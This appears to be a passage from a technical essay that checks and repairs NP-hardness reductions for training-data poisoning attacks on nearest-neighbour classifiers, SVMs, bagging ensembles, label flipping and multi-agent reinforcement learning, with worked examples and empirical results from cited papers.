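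When any value from 0 to 1 is allowed, choosing different test rows or guards can't repair the proof unless P = NP, as long as the attacker controls one row and must spoil every test row. Write x for the editable row, tⱼ for test row j, and rⱼ for the distance from tⱼ to its nearest fixed training row. The attack succeeds if |x − tⱼ|² < rⱼ² for every j, which expands to

|x|² − 2tⱼ·x + |tⱼ|² − rⱼ² < 0.

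The term |x|² is the same for every test row, and everything else is linear in x. The attacker can therefore minimise |x|² + v, where v is at least as large as each of the linear parts, and a successful attack exists exactly when the minimum is below zero. This is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. If the attacker is limited to 0, 1 and blank, the allowed points are still discrete, so some other gadget might work.

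Barceló and colleagues found a similar divide in the related problem of how far an input must move before a nearest-neighbour classifier changes its label. They solve it in polynomial time for squared Euclidean distance, real-valued features and any fixed number of neighbours, also by convex quadratic programming. They prove it NP-complete when features can only be 0 or 1. However, some nearest-neighbour attacks are hard even with real-valued features. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove this for an attacker who wants as many errors as possible but doesn't need one on every test row.

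The value 1/2 has caused the same trouble in a published proof. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study whether some permitted input to a network leads to a permitted output, and they correct a 2017 reduction from 3-SAT by Katz and colleagues. The network uses the function ReLU(x), which is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Its gadget for a clause with literal values a, b and c computes

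1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 when at least one literal is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. If every input is 1/2, then every literal has the value 1/2, their sum is 1.5, and the gadget outputs 1 for every clause. The proof therefore needed another gadget to reject values in the middle. Katz and colleagues used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

and claimed that, for inputs from 0 to 1, its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1, the input 0.5 gives an output of 0, which passes the test. Sälzer and Lange point out that for any ε up to 1/2, every input from 0 to 1 passes. They replace the gadget with

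ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and at no other value. With this change the reduction is correct, so the flaw was in the proof and not in the claim that the problem is NP-hard.

No guard row can replace that repaired gadget. A network can accept 0 and 1 while rejecting 1/2, but the points close enough to a test row to spoil it form a ball, and a ball that contains two points also contains their midpoint.

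Marro and Lombardi instead map every feature value to true or false. Their attacker starts from an input with 1/2 in every feature and may change each feature by up to 1/2. The network treats values above 1/2 as true and all others as false before it evaluates the formula. In-between values therefore can't satisfy a formula that no true/false assignment satisfies. The starting input would represent the all-false assignment, so they build the network to label it 0 whatever the formula is.

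The simplest repair for the nearest-neighbour construction is to keep the edit set as first stated, with only 0 and 1 allowed in the yes/no cells. That would fit an attacker who has to submit data through a form that rejects blank answers. Such restrictions are common. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey complexity results on finding input changes that alter a prediction, and report that almost all of these results assume binary features. A theorem with this restriction does not cover an attacker who can also leave cells blank.

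### A checklist for a reduction

These checks apply to any proof of this type, whatever the learner.

1. Does the translation go from 3-SAT to poisoning? It has to start from an arbitrary formula and end with a table. A paper may contain translations in both directions for different purposes. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by reducing known hard problems to theirs, then translate their own problem into a satisfiability formula so that a solver can find explanations. The solver handles datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes, but that second translation plays no part in the hardness proof.

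2. Is the table small enough? Count the rows, the columns and the digits in each number, including any repeated rows. All of these must be at most polynomial in the size of the formula. A gadget with one row for each assignment would need 2ⁿ rows, and merely writing out the table would then take exponential time.

3. Does the proof cover both implications? Going from a satisfying assignment to an attack is usually the easier one, since we get to choose the attack. The converse has to start from any attack within the edit set, including those that don't look like an assignment. In the construction above, this meant dealing with an attacker who leaves z at n. A quick test is to run the eight-clause formula through the gadget and look for an attack that makes all eight errors.

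4. Can a computer write down every number exactly? In the example with n = 4, it would be natural to put s² halfway between its limits, at 2.75, but then s is an irrational number that no table can store. For n of at least 4, some multiple of 1/n always lies in the permitted range for s, and for n = 3 we can use 5/3, so a short fraction is always available. Barceló and colleagues faced the same problem with a distance limit that involved a square root, and solved it by repeating every column a carefully chosen number of times, which made the limit a whole number.

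Sälzer and Lange found that the 2017 proof of membership in NP used a guessed real-valued input as its certificate, without showing that a reasonably short one exists. Their own certificate records which linear piece of each ReLU is in use. With those pieces fixed, what remains is a linear program, which has a solution of polynomial length if it has one at all. Marro and Lombardi avoid the question by assuming that all inputs have a fixed size and precision. They also need a gap between neighbouring inputs for their true/false threshold, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and can't jump from 0 to 1 at a single point.

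5. What happens in a tie? The strict inequalities for s² rule out ties between the editable row and a guard. Suppose we had used the rounder number s = 1.5 in the example, so that s² is exactly 2.25. A clause with one true literal would then put the editable row at the same distance as the guard. If the learner breaks ties in favour of plus, a test row is wrong only when at least two of its three literals are true. "At least two of a, b and c" means the same as "(a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c)", and a formula made of two-literal clauses is a 2-SAT formula, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A small slip in s would thus turn a hard problem into an easy one. At the other limit, s² = 3.25, a tie-break in favour of minus would let every attack with z = 0 succeed. If a proof can't avoid ties, it has to state a rule for them, as Barceló and colleagues do by giving ambiguous inputs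 the positive label.

6. Which edits did the gadget forget to exclude? Go through everything the edit set allows and calculate the effect of each edit. Some extra freedom is harmless. If the attacker may set z to any number, 0 is still the best choice, because every test row has z = 0. If the yes/no cells accept any whole number, replacing a 7 with 1 or a −3 with 0 brings the editable row closer to every test row, so the proof still holds. But if the attacker may also flip labels, changing every guard to minus gives m errors without any attention to the formula, and the budget of n + 1 cells allows this whenever m is at most n + 1.

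Edits can also affect distances through preprocessing. Suppose the pipeline fills a blank with the average of its column in the training table instead of 1/2. Take a column where nine guards hold 1, one guard holds 0, and the rest are blank. If the editable row has 0 there, the average is 9/11, and a blank in a test row adds about 0.67 to the squared distance. If the editable row has 1, the average is 10/11 and the blank adds less than 0.01. The variable therefore affects test rows whose clauses don't contain it, and two such columns can change the distance more than a false literal does. The original choice of s then no longer separates true clauses from false ones.

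## Published reductions from 3-SAT and how complete their proofs are

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no published reduction from 3-SAT to choosing which cells of a training table to corrupt. Gupta and colleagues instead reduce from vertex cover, a graph problem, in their proof for label flips. The closest result is about repairing a table. *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs* (Zhen, Prayoga and colleagues, 2026) reduces 3-SAT to deciding whether a missing value could affect a support vector machine (SVM). *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller proof, but for a poisoning attack that involves no table. Kantchelian and colleagues and Artelt and colleagues prove results about changing the input to a fixed model.

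| Proof | Question | Edit set | Variable gadget | Clause gadget | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhen and colleagues | Can this row become a support vector? | blank cells, filled with −1 or 1 | one or more blanks | rows at unstated positions | a sketch |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Can the attacker force a behaviour on a learning agent? | any behaviour of a second agent | that agent's action in one state | a state where it picks a literal | full, with small slips |
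| Kantchelian and colleagues | Does any input get the positive label? | the input, any real values | one feature | one decision tree | full |
| Artelt and colleagues | How cheaply can an input reach a target output? | the input, 0 or 1 | one feature | eight stored rows | short, but easy to complete |

### A repair theorem for support vector machines

A linear SVM gives each row x a score w·x + b and predicts plus when the score is positive. Write y = 1 for the label plus and y = −1 for minus. Training chooses w and b to minimise

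½|w|² + C × (the sum over all rows of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))).

The first term favours a wide margin, and the constant C sets the penalty for rows inside it. A row with y(w·x + b) above 1 adds nothing to the penalty, and deleting it would leave the model unchanged. The other rows, which determine the boundary, are the support vectors.

Zhen and colleagues consider a table with blanks that someone has to fill in, perhaps by paying an expert. A row can stay incomplete if no values for the blanks would make it a support vector. They define the minimal repair as the smallest set of incomplete rows to fill in so that the remaining blanks don't affect the model. On a malware table where 20% of the rows were incomplete, their approximate method filled in about 19% of those rows and reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 95.6% when every true value was restored.

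According to the theorem, deciding whether a given row belongs to the minimal repair is NP-hard. A row belongs to it exactly when some way of filling in the missing values makes that row a support vector. An attacker who chooses values for a few cells faces the same kind of search, so a proof of this theorem would provide most of a proof about poisoning.

The proof gives each variable in the formula one or more rows with a blank entry. Filling the blank with 1 means the variable is true, and −1 means it is false. Other rows represent the clauses. Some way of filling the blanks is supposed to make one designated row a support vector exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

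### What the proof leaves open

Zhen and colleagues explicitly give the encoding of the variables and the last step, which finds the whole minimal repair by deciding about each row in turn. They assert the steps in between without proving them. They don't give the positions of the clause rows or a value for C, and write only that "suitably tuning the soft-margin parameter C" and placing the points correctly will produce the required behaviour. They also state both implications between satisfying assignments and support vectors without deriving either.

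A variable may also have a blank in each of several rows. These are separate cells, so a filling could make the variable true in one row and false in another. The proof needs either a gadget that rules this out or a construction with one blank per variable.

The explanation of why the clauses work has a deeper problem: the SVM doesn't choose the values. Zhen and colleagues argue that a false clause would cause a large penalty, so the SVM will "prefer" values that satisfy the formula. But each filling produces its own table and its own trained model, and the question is whether *any* filling makes the designated row a support vector, however large the penalty.

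The proof also allows each blank only two values, whereas elsewhere in the paper a blank can hold any value in an interval. Another theorem in the paper, that checking the two ends of each interval is enough, would close this gap, but this table shows that the theorem is false.

| Row | First column | Second column | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank, from 1 to 1.5 | 0 | plus |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | plus |
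| 3 | 2 | −2 | plus |
| 4 | 0 | blank, from −4 to 4 | minus |

C = 10 is large enough to keep every row out of the margin. If row 4 has 0 in its blank, row 1 is the closest plus row and so is a support vector. If row 4 has 4 there, the only plus support vector is row 2, and if it has −4, the only one is row 3. In those two cases, row 1 is outside the margin whatever its own blank contains. Row 1 therefore matters only when the value in row 4's blank is in the middle of the range, and checking only the ends would miss this.

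### Completing the proof and turning it into an attack

To turn the repair theorem into a theorem about attacks, we need an attacker who writes values into cells, a budget, and a damage target. A row that becomes a support vector does not necessarily do damage, because it might move the boundary without changing any prediction that matters. The construction below, which is not from the paper by Zhen and colleagues, supplies all three parts and fills the gaps in their proof.

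Take a formula with k variables, whose clauses each use three distinct variables. The table has one column per variable and a column z.

| Row | Variable columns | z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | all 0 | 0 | plus |
| Clause row, one per clause | −1 for each positive literal, 1 for each negated one, 0 elsewhere | −2 | plus |
| Editable row | all 0 | 1 | minus |
| Test row | all 0 | (k + 1)/2 − 0.05 | minus |

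The attacker may change each of the k zeros in the editable row to any value from −1 to 1, and succeeds if the model labels the test row plus. The z column alone separates the two labels by a distance of at least 1, and with C = 3, rows never fall inside the SVM's margin.

The boundary then has a simple description. Write e for the editable row and p for the point closest to e among all weighted averages of the plus rows. The boundary lies halfway between e and p, at right angles to the line joining them. It crosses the z axis at the height h where a point is equally far from both:

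h = (|e|² − |p|²) / (2(1 − p_z)),

where p_z is the z value of p. The test row gets the label plus exactly when it lies below h. Before the attack, |e|² = 1 and p is the anchor, so h is 1/2 and the model labels the test row correctly.

The attacker needs to raise h. Since |e|² is at most k + 1 and p_z is never positive, h is at most (k + 1)/2. It reaches this value only if every edited cell is −1 or 1 and p is the anchor. The anchor is the closest point as long as e·c ≤ 0 for every clause row c. If true literals count as 1 and false ones as −1, then

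e·c = −(the sum of the clause's three literals) − 2.

This is 1 when all three literals are false and at most −1 otherwise.

*If the formula is satisfiable, the attack succeeds.* The attacker copies a satisfying assignment into the editable row. Every e·c is then negative, p is the anchor, and h = (k + 1)/2, just above the test row.

*If an attack succeeds, the formula is satisfiable.* Success requires h > (k + 1)/2 − 0.05, so |e|² > k + 0.9. Each edited cell therefore has a square above 0.9, which puts it within about 0.05 of −1 or 1. We read its sign as true or false. If some clause is false, its row c has e·c > 0.8. Since |c|² = 7, moving from the anchor towards c reduces the squared distance to e by at least 0.8²/7, or about 0.09. Hence |e − p|² ≤ |e|² − 0.09, which rearranges to e·p ≥ 0.045. No clause row has e·c above 1, so p must put a total weight of at least 0.045 on the clause rows.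 Each of them has z = −2, so p_z ≤ −0.09 and h ≤ (k + 1)/2.18. With three or more variables, this is below the test row, which contradicts the attack's success, so every clause must be true.

The attack problem is therefore NP-hard for an ordinary SVM with one editable row and one test row. With three variables and the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the test row is at 1.95. The assignment 100 gives h = 2, so the attack works, while 000 gives h = 1.5. On the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the previous section, all eight assignments give h = 1.5. Intermediate values reduce |e|² and lower the boundary, so they don't help the attacker as they do in the nearest-neighbour construction.

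We can recover the repair theorem by treating the k editable cells as blanks and replacing the test row with one more training row. The new row has label minus, z = k + 0.95, 0 in the variable columns, and a blank in a new column where every other row has 0. It becomes a support vector if it lies inside the margin of the model trained without it. The minus edge of that margin passes through e and crosses the z axis at (|e|² − e·p)/(1 − p_z). By the same argument, this crossing point exceeds k + 0.95 for some filling exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The theorem of Zhen and colleagues is therefore correct, even for blanks that can hold any value in an interval.

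### Forcing a behaviour on a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses the rewards from its actions to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Mohammadi and colleagues study a victim agent that learns alongside a second agent, its peer. An attacker controls the peer during the victim's training and wants the victim to learn a target policy, but can't change the victim's rewards or the rules of the environment.

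A small example from the paper shows how this restricts the attacker. The peer plays a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and r for sitting out. The attacker wants the victim to sit out. If the peer plays a and b equally often, trying to match earns 0.5 on average, so the victim sits out if r is 0.6. If r is 0.4, the peer cannot make sitting out the best choice.

The decision problem is whether any policy for the peer, with no budget limit, forces the target policy. The target policy must beat, by at least a fixed amount ε, every policy that differs from it in a state the victim visits. Mohammadi and colleagues reduce from 3-SAT by turning a formula with m clauses into a game.

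1. The game moves from its starting state to one of m clause states, chosen at random.
2. In a clause state, the peer picks one of the clause's three literals, and the game moves to the state for that literal.
3. In the state for xⱼ, the target policy moves on to a "value state" for the variable. The alternative is to take a reward of γ and end the game. In the state for not xⱼ, the target policy ends the game with nothing, and the alternative is to move to the value state.
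4. In the value state for xⱼ, the victim receives 1 + δ if the peer plays its first action and −δ otherwise.

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. Let R be the average reward in the value state for xⱼ. In the state for xⱼ, the victim compares γR with γ, so it adopts the target policy there only if R is above 1. In the state for not xⱼ, it compares 0 with γR, so it adopts the target policy there only if R is below 0.

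R can't be both above 1 and below 0, so the peer can't pick xⱼ in one clause and ¬xⱼ in another without giving the victim a reason to deviate. The SVM proof lacked this kind of consistency gadget. If the peer forces the target policy, the literals it picks are consistent and include at least one from every clause, so making them true satisfies the formula. Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, the peer can force the target policy by picking a true literal in each clause and playing its first action only in the value states of the true variables.

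The peer may also randomise, but an even mix in a value state gives R = 1/2, which makes both xⱼ and not xⱼ unusable. Intermediate choices caused problems in other reductions, but here they only disadvantage the attacker.

The reward δ must be large enough to produce an advantage of ε. The victim might reach a particular literal in only one of the m clauses, and the reward arrives after three steps, so Mohammadi and colleagues set δ = εm/((1 − γ)γ³). With 400 clauses, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, δ is about 55. It stays short enough to write down for any formula.

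The proof specifies every state, move and reward and covers both directions, but it needs a few corrections. The printed list of moves appears to give the same action two destinations in the state for not xⱼ, and to omit the move that ends the game after a value state. The intended moves are clear from the argument. The construction uses rewards of minus infinity to stop the victim from choosing the wrong action elsewhere. An algorithm's input cannot contain an infinite number, but a large finite penalty would work as well.

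The problem is hard because the peer influences both which states the victim reaches and what the victim earns there. Mohammadi and colleagues show that if the peer can't affect how the victim moves between states, and the victim visits every state, the conditions for a successful attack are linear and the problem is easy to solve.

They also mention a version closer to tabular poisoning, where the attacker controls the peer while data is recorded and the victim learns from that data. The record is a training table with one row per step. The theorem would then cover only changes to the table that some policy of the peer could produce. An attacker who could write any reward into the table could always force the target policy, so the decision problem would be trivial.

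### Clause gadgets for a fixed model

Kantchelian and colleagues use one decision tree per clause. The tree tests the clause's three variables in turn and stops at the first true literal, so it needs only three tests and four leaves, rather than a leaf for each of the eight combinations of values. Each test only compares a feature with 0.5, so the proof covers all real-valued inputs.

In the nearest-neighbour gadget of Artelt and colleagues, the model stores eight rows for each of c clauses, one for every way of setting the clause's three variables, with 1/2 in all the other columns. The row that makes the clause false has the label cM, where M is a large number, and the other seven have the label 0. The model outputs the average label of the c rows closest to the input.

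In a formula with seven variables, the clause (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) has eight stored rows. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, the row that begins 1, 0, 1 matches the first three columns and differs by 1/2 in each of the other four, so its squared distance from the input is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The other seven rows differ from the input in at least one of the first three columns, so their squared distance is at least 2. The same holds for every clause, so the c closest rows are the matching ones, one per clause, and the output is M times the number of false clauses.

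The paper leaves the reader to do this calculation, which completes the proof for inputs of 0s and 1s. An input of 1/2 in every column would be equally far from all the stored rows, but this case doesn't arise because Artelt and colleagues state their theorem only for binary inputs.

Their gadget also proves that approximating the problem is NP-hard. The problem is to minimise the squared distance between the output and a target, here 0, plus a penalty for changing the input. Suppose that the penalty is never more than 100 and that an algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, of the best result. Artelt and colleagues would then choose M = 10,241. A satisfying assignment has a total of at most 100, so if one exists, the algorithm must return a total of at most 100 × 2²⁰, or 104,857,600. Any input that leaves a clause false has a total of at least M², which is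 104,878,081, so the algorithm would have to find a satisfying assignment. Because M can be exponentially large and still take only polynomially many digits to write, even very rough approximation is NP-hard.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) applies the same approach to language models. It proves that choosing a prompt for a given transformer is NP-complete, by building a transformer and a dataset from the formula.

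Each of these proofs encodes the true/false values in the input, whereas a poisoning attacker has to encode them in the table. For nearest neighbours, swapping the two roles is enough, as in the previous section, because distance is symmetric.

The tree gadget has no such symmetry. A fixed test row follows the same path through a fixed tree, so the clause trees would give it the same score whatever the attacker wanted to encode. The attacker's edits would have to change the splits or the leaf values. Tree learners usually choose splits one at a time from the top down, so a single changed cell can alter the first split and everything below it. Random forests also train each tree on a random sample of rows, which a proof would have to account for.

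## Checking reductions from other problems

3-SAT is a natural starting point when the attacker has to set many cells and each has two options. It is less convenient when the attacker wants to change as few rows as possible. An assignment gives every variable a value, and 3-SAT does not penalise "true" more than "false", so a reduction from it needs extra gadgets to make the budget a constraint. In the earlier nearest-neighbour construction, for example, the budget was large enough to allow every useful edit.

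A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The vertex cover problem asks whether a graph has a cover of at most k vertices, so k acts as a budget. A triangle needs two vertices, because any single vertex leaves the opposite edge uncovered.

Vertex cover is NP-complete and translates easily into poisoning. Vertices become rows, choosing a vertex means editing its row, and each edge becomes a condition that holds only if the attacker edits at least one of the two corresponding rows. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* uses vertex cover to prove that training a monotone conjunction is hard. In its reduction, the graph has a cover of at most k vertices exactly when some conjunction makes at most k errors on the constructed table. The proof for naive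 Bayes classifiers in the next section also starts from vertex cover.

### Flipping the fewest labels

Gupta and colleagues prove, by reduction from vertex cover, that deciding whether flipping fewer than κ labels can change the prediction on one test row is NP-complete. The linear classifier predicts the positive class when the weighted sum of the columns plus an intercept b is at least 0.

The table has one column per vertex and one extra column. A vertex row has the label minus and a 1 in its own column. An edge row has the label plus and a 1 in the extra column and in the columns of its two ends. The test row has a 1 only in the extra column, and the attacker wants it labeled minus. The first six columns below show this for a triangle, and the last two give the scores of two classifiers, A and B.

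| Row | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Extra | Label | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | minus | 3 | −1 |
| Vertex 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | minus | 3 | −1 |
| Vertex 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus | −1 | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | plus | 5 | 1 |
| Edge 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | plus | 1 | 1 |
| Edge 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | plus | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | minus wanted | −1 | −1 |

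*If the graph has a small cover, a few flips are enough.* The attacker flips the rows for the vertices in the cover to plus. A suitable classifier has weight 3 for each vertex in the cover, −1 for every other column, and b = 0. Classifier A is this classifier for the cover {v₁, v₂}. Every edge has an end in the cover, so each edge's row scores at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The test row scores −1, as the attacker wanted.

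*If a few flips are enough, the graph has a small cover.* Suppose first that b = 0. The test row gets the label minus, so the extra column has a negative weight. An edge row that keeps its label scores at least 0, so the weights of its two ends must add up to more than 0. Both weights would be negative if neither vertex row had flipped, so every unflipped edge row has a flipped end. The flipped vertices, together with either end of each flipped edge row, therefore form a cover with no more vertices than there were flips. No single flip can succeed in the triangle, because its smallest cover has two vertices.

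The argument needs b = 0, but Gupta and colleagues allow any intercept. An unflipped vertex row then implies only that its weight plus b is negative, so the weight itself may be positive. Classifier B, with weight 1 in every column and b = −2, fits all six original labels and still labels the test row minus, so the attacker succeeds without flipping anything. The same weights work for every graph. The printed reduction therefore turns every graph into a table with the answer "yes", even when the graph has no small cover.

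The theorem still holds after a small change to the table, which is to add κ rows of zeros with the label plus. A classifier gives identical rows identical labels, and an attacker with fewer than κ flips cannot change them all, so these rows stay plus. Their score is b, so b must be at least 0. An unflipped vertex row then has a negative weight again, and the second half of the proof works. The first half works with b = 0.5 and the other weights as before. If the table can't contain duplicates, the new rows can have different values below 0.5 in the extra column. Since κ never needs to exceed the number of vertices plus one, the table stays small.

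### What the theorem assumes about the learner

The theorem concerns only whether a suitable linear classifier exists. For a given classifier, the attacker must flip the labels of exactly those rows of the clean table that it gets wrong. The attacker's task is therefore to find the classifier with the fewest errors on the clean table among those that give the test row the wanted label. This is a training problem with one extra condition. The proof doesn't involve predicting how a particular learner would react to an edit.

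The attack in the proof can fail against a real learner, such as an SVM that Mohgaonkar and colleagues analyse. This SVM has no intercept, and its error penalty C is so small that every training row has the same influence whatever the labels are. Its prediction depends on a single sum, which adds the test row's similarity to each training row labelled plus and subtracts its similarity to each one labelled minus.

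In the triangle table, with the dot product as the similarity and C at most 1/9, each vertex row has similarity 0 to the test row and each edge row has similarity 1. The sum is 3, so the SVM predicts plus. Flipping vertex rows 1 and 2, as in the proof, leaves the sum at 3 and the prediction unchanged. Flipping two edge rows instead changes the sum to −1.

For this kind of SVM, the attacker can always minimise the number of flips by flipping the rows with the largest contributions first, without having to find a vertex cover. In a star graph with ten edges, the smallest vertex cover is just the centre, but the attacker needs six flips.

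### Bounds on the number of flips

Gupta and colleagues also compute upper and lower bounds on the fewest flips. For small tables, a mixed-integer program finds the exact number. For larger ones, they randomly split the table into parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. Any attack that succeeds on the whole table also succeeds on each part, so the sum is a lower bound. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the test row with the wanted label, train a classifier, and count its errors on the original rows.

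They ran this on 15 datasets, and the table gives averages over test rows for six of them. The last column is the share of test rows that got the intended label from a classifier retrained on the data with the upper bound's flips.

| Dataset | Training rows | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
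| Film reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emotion in text, BERT features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

Computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test row, and computing the lower bound took less than four. The two bounds are often far apart, and on several datasets the lower bound is close to zero. The lower bound can still be useful for individual rows, since on the census data it is above 500 for 5% of test rows.

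For one handwritten 0, changing two training labels is enough for some linear classifier to classify it as a 4. But on that dataset, retraining gave the intended label for only 17% of test rows, and for the rest the learner found a different classifier.

The definition can also overstate how many flips an attacker needs. It requires the classifier to fit every label in the edited table, so if no linear classifier fits the clean table, the count includes rows that the model would get wrong without any attack. Gupta and colleagues compare their tool with IP-Relabel, a method that uses the model and its loss function to look for flips that change the model's prediction. On the film reviews, IP-Relabel proposed 67 flips on average, against an upper bound of 1,758, and 61% of test rows got the wanted label after retraining. The lower bounds can be too high for the same reason, so a lower bound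 of 560 flips does not guarantee that an ordinary learner can withstand 559.

### One inserted row against nearest neighbours

The vertices outside a vertex cover form an independent set, meaning that no edge joins two of them. Finding the smallest cover is therefore the same as finding the largest independent set. Vartanian and colleagues reduce from independent set because their attacker wants as many wrong predictions as possible. They prove that the best attack on nearest-neighbour classification is NP-hard to find, even if the learner uses only the nearest row (k = 1) and the attacker inserts only one row and can choose any real values for it.

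Suppose every training row is labelled plus and the attacker inserts one row labelled minus. The new row changes the prediction for a test row if it is closer to that test row than any training row is. Each test row is therefore the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its nearest training row, and the attacker wants a point inside as many balls as possible. The convex program from the earlier construction makes it easy to check whether some point lies in all the balls, but choosing which test rows to give up is hard.

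The reduction uses one column for each of the graph's d vertices. With the distances scaled to simple numbers, it works as follows.

- For vertex i, there is a test row with 1 in column i and a training row with 2 there. All other cells are 0. The ball has radius 1 and just touches the origin.
- For edge ij, there is a test row with −1 in columns i and j and a training row with −(2 − ε) in both, where ε is small. This ball falls just short of the origin. The test row appears d times.

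Writing x for the inserted row and η for 4ε − 2ε², the conditions for spoiling a test row are:

vertex i: |x|² < 2xᵢ
edge ij: |x|² < −2(xᵢ + xⱼ) − η

The attacker can spoil the row for vertex i only if xᵢ is positive, and the row for edge ij only if xᵢ + xⱼ is negative, so it can't spoil an edge row and the rows of both its ends. Leaving an edge row unspoiled loses d errors, and all the vertex rows together add only d, so the best attack spoils every edge row and at least one vertex row. The vertices whose rows it spoils therefore form an independent set.

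Conversely, given an independent set, the attacker enters 1/(4d) in the set's columns and −1/(2d) in the others. With ε = 1/(16d), this row spoils every edge row and the vertex row of every vertex in the set. The maximum number of errors is therefore d times the number of edges, plus the size of the largest independent set. For the triangle, the inserted row (1/12, −1/6, −1/6) spoils 10 of the 12 test rows, the most any row can spoil.

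Adding equal numbers of plus and minus copies of each test row to the training table extends the theorem to larger odd k, because the copies' votes cancel and one more neighbour decides the result. To extend it to attackers who insert several rows, Vartanian and colleagues place copies of the whole construction side by side. The printed spacing, three times the radius of a vertex ball, is too small because a training row in one copy can be the nearest neighbour of a test row in the next. A spacing of ten times the radius avoids this.

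The hardness depends on having many columns, since the construction uses one per vertex. For a fixed number of columns d, an algorithm by Crama, Hansen and Jaumard finds the best single row in about nᵈ⁺¹ steps for n points. With 1,000 points, that is about 10⁹ steps for two columns and 10⁹³ for 30.

Vartanian and colleagues use a different algorithm, which builds up sets of balls that share a common point. It considers a larger set only if every subset with one ball fewer has a common point. The search can take exponential time, but it can be stopped at any moment and return the best row found so far. To insert several rows, they repeat the search, adding one row each time. For k = 1, if every search runs to the end, this greedy method causes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible number of errors. For larger k, this guaranteed fraction is divided by k/2, rounded up to a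 whole number.

The attack was tested on MNIST, a set of digit images with 784 pixel values per row, and on HAPT, a set of sensor recordings of daily activities with 561 columns. The training tables had 10,000 and 6,000 rows, respectively. Each attacker had 50 target test rows. Inserting ten rows changed more than half of the predictions after at most ten minutes of search on a 128-core machine.

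In small random tables with 128 training rows and ten test rows, the attacker's best single row spoiled an average of two test rows when the tables had two columns, and all ten when they had 32. Compressing MNIST to 32 columns reduced the attacker's success by 12% to 26%, depending on the budget, while the model's error rate rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%. On HAPT, the same compression reduced the attacker's success by 8% to 11% and raised the error rate from 8.7% to 11.1%. Using fewer columns therefore reduces the damage, but it also makes the best attack quicker to compute.

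### A bagging proof in the wrong direction

Bagging trains several sub-classifiers, each on its own sample of the training rows, and combines their predictions by voting. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) study how many predictions an attacker can change by modifying at most r rows. They assume that the attacker fully controls a sub-classifier once its sample contains a modified row.

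Their appendix describes the attack using a binary variable for each row and each sub-classifier, and further binary variables for the predictions. Linear inequalities link the variables, which gives a binary integer linear program (BILP). Solving BILPs is NP-hard in general, and they conclude that the attack problem is "NP-hard as it can be formulated as a BILP problem".

This translation goes in the wrong direction, as with the shortest-route problem earlier. It shows only that an integer-programming solver can find the best attack. A hardness proof would have to turn arbitrary instances of a known hard problem into bagged ensembles.

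A simple case shows that the argument can't be valid. Suppose no two samples overlap, there is one test row, and 11 sub-classifiers vote 7 to 4. Each modified row changes one vote, so the attacker needs two rows to make it 5 to 6. Finding the best attack only takes counting. But the appendix's translation into an integer program applies to this case too, so by the same reasoning this counting problem would be NP-hard. Gupta and colleagues also write their attack as an integer program, but they use it only to compute bounds, and they prove hardness separately.

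The conclusion about bagging is nevertheless correct, and vertex cover gives a proof. The following reduction is not from the paper. Take a graph with m edges and build an ensemble with these parts:

- one training row per vertex, and one sub-classifier per edge, whose sample is the rows of its two ends
- m − 1 filler sub-classifiers, each with two training rows that no other sample contains
- one test row, different from every training row.

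All training rows have the label plus, so all 2m − 1 sub-classifiers vote plus. The attacker needs m votes to change the prediction.

If the graph has a cover of at most r vertices, the attacker can succeed by modifying the rows in the cover. Every edge has an endpoint in the cover, so the attacker controls all m edge sub-classifiers.

*If an attack with at most r rows succeeds, the graph has a cover of at most r vertices.* Suppose f of the modified rows belong to fillers. These rows give the attacker at most f votes, so the other modified rows must reach at least m − f edges. At most f edges remain, so replacing the f filler rows with one endpoint of each remaining edge gives a cover of at most r vertices.

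The triangle gives five sub-classifiers, and the attacker needs three votes. Modifying one vertex row gives two votes, and modifying two gives three.

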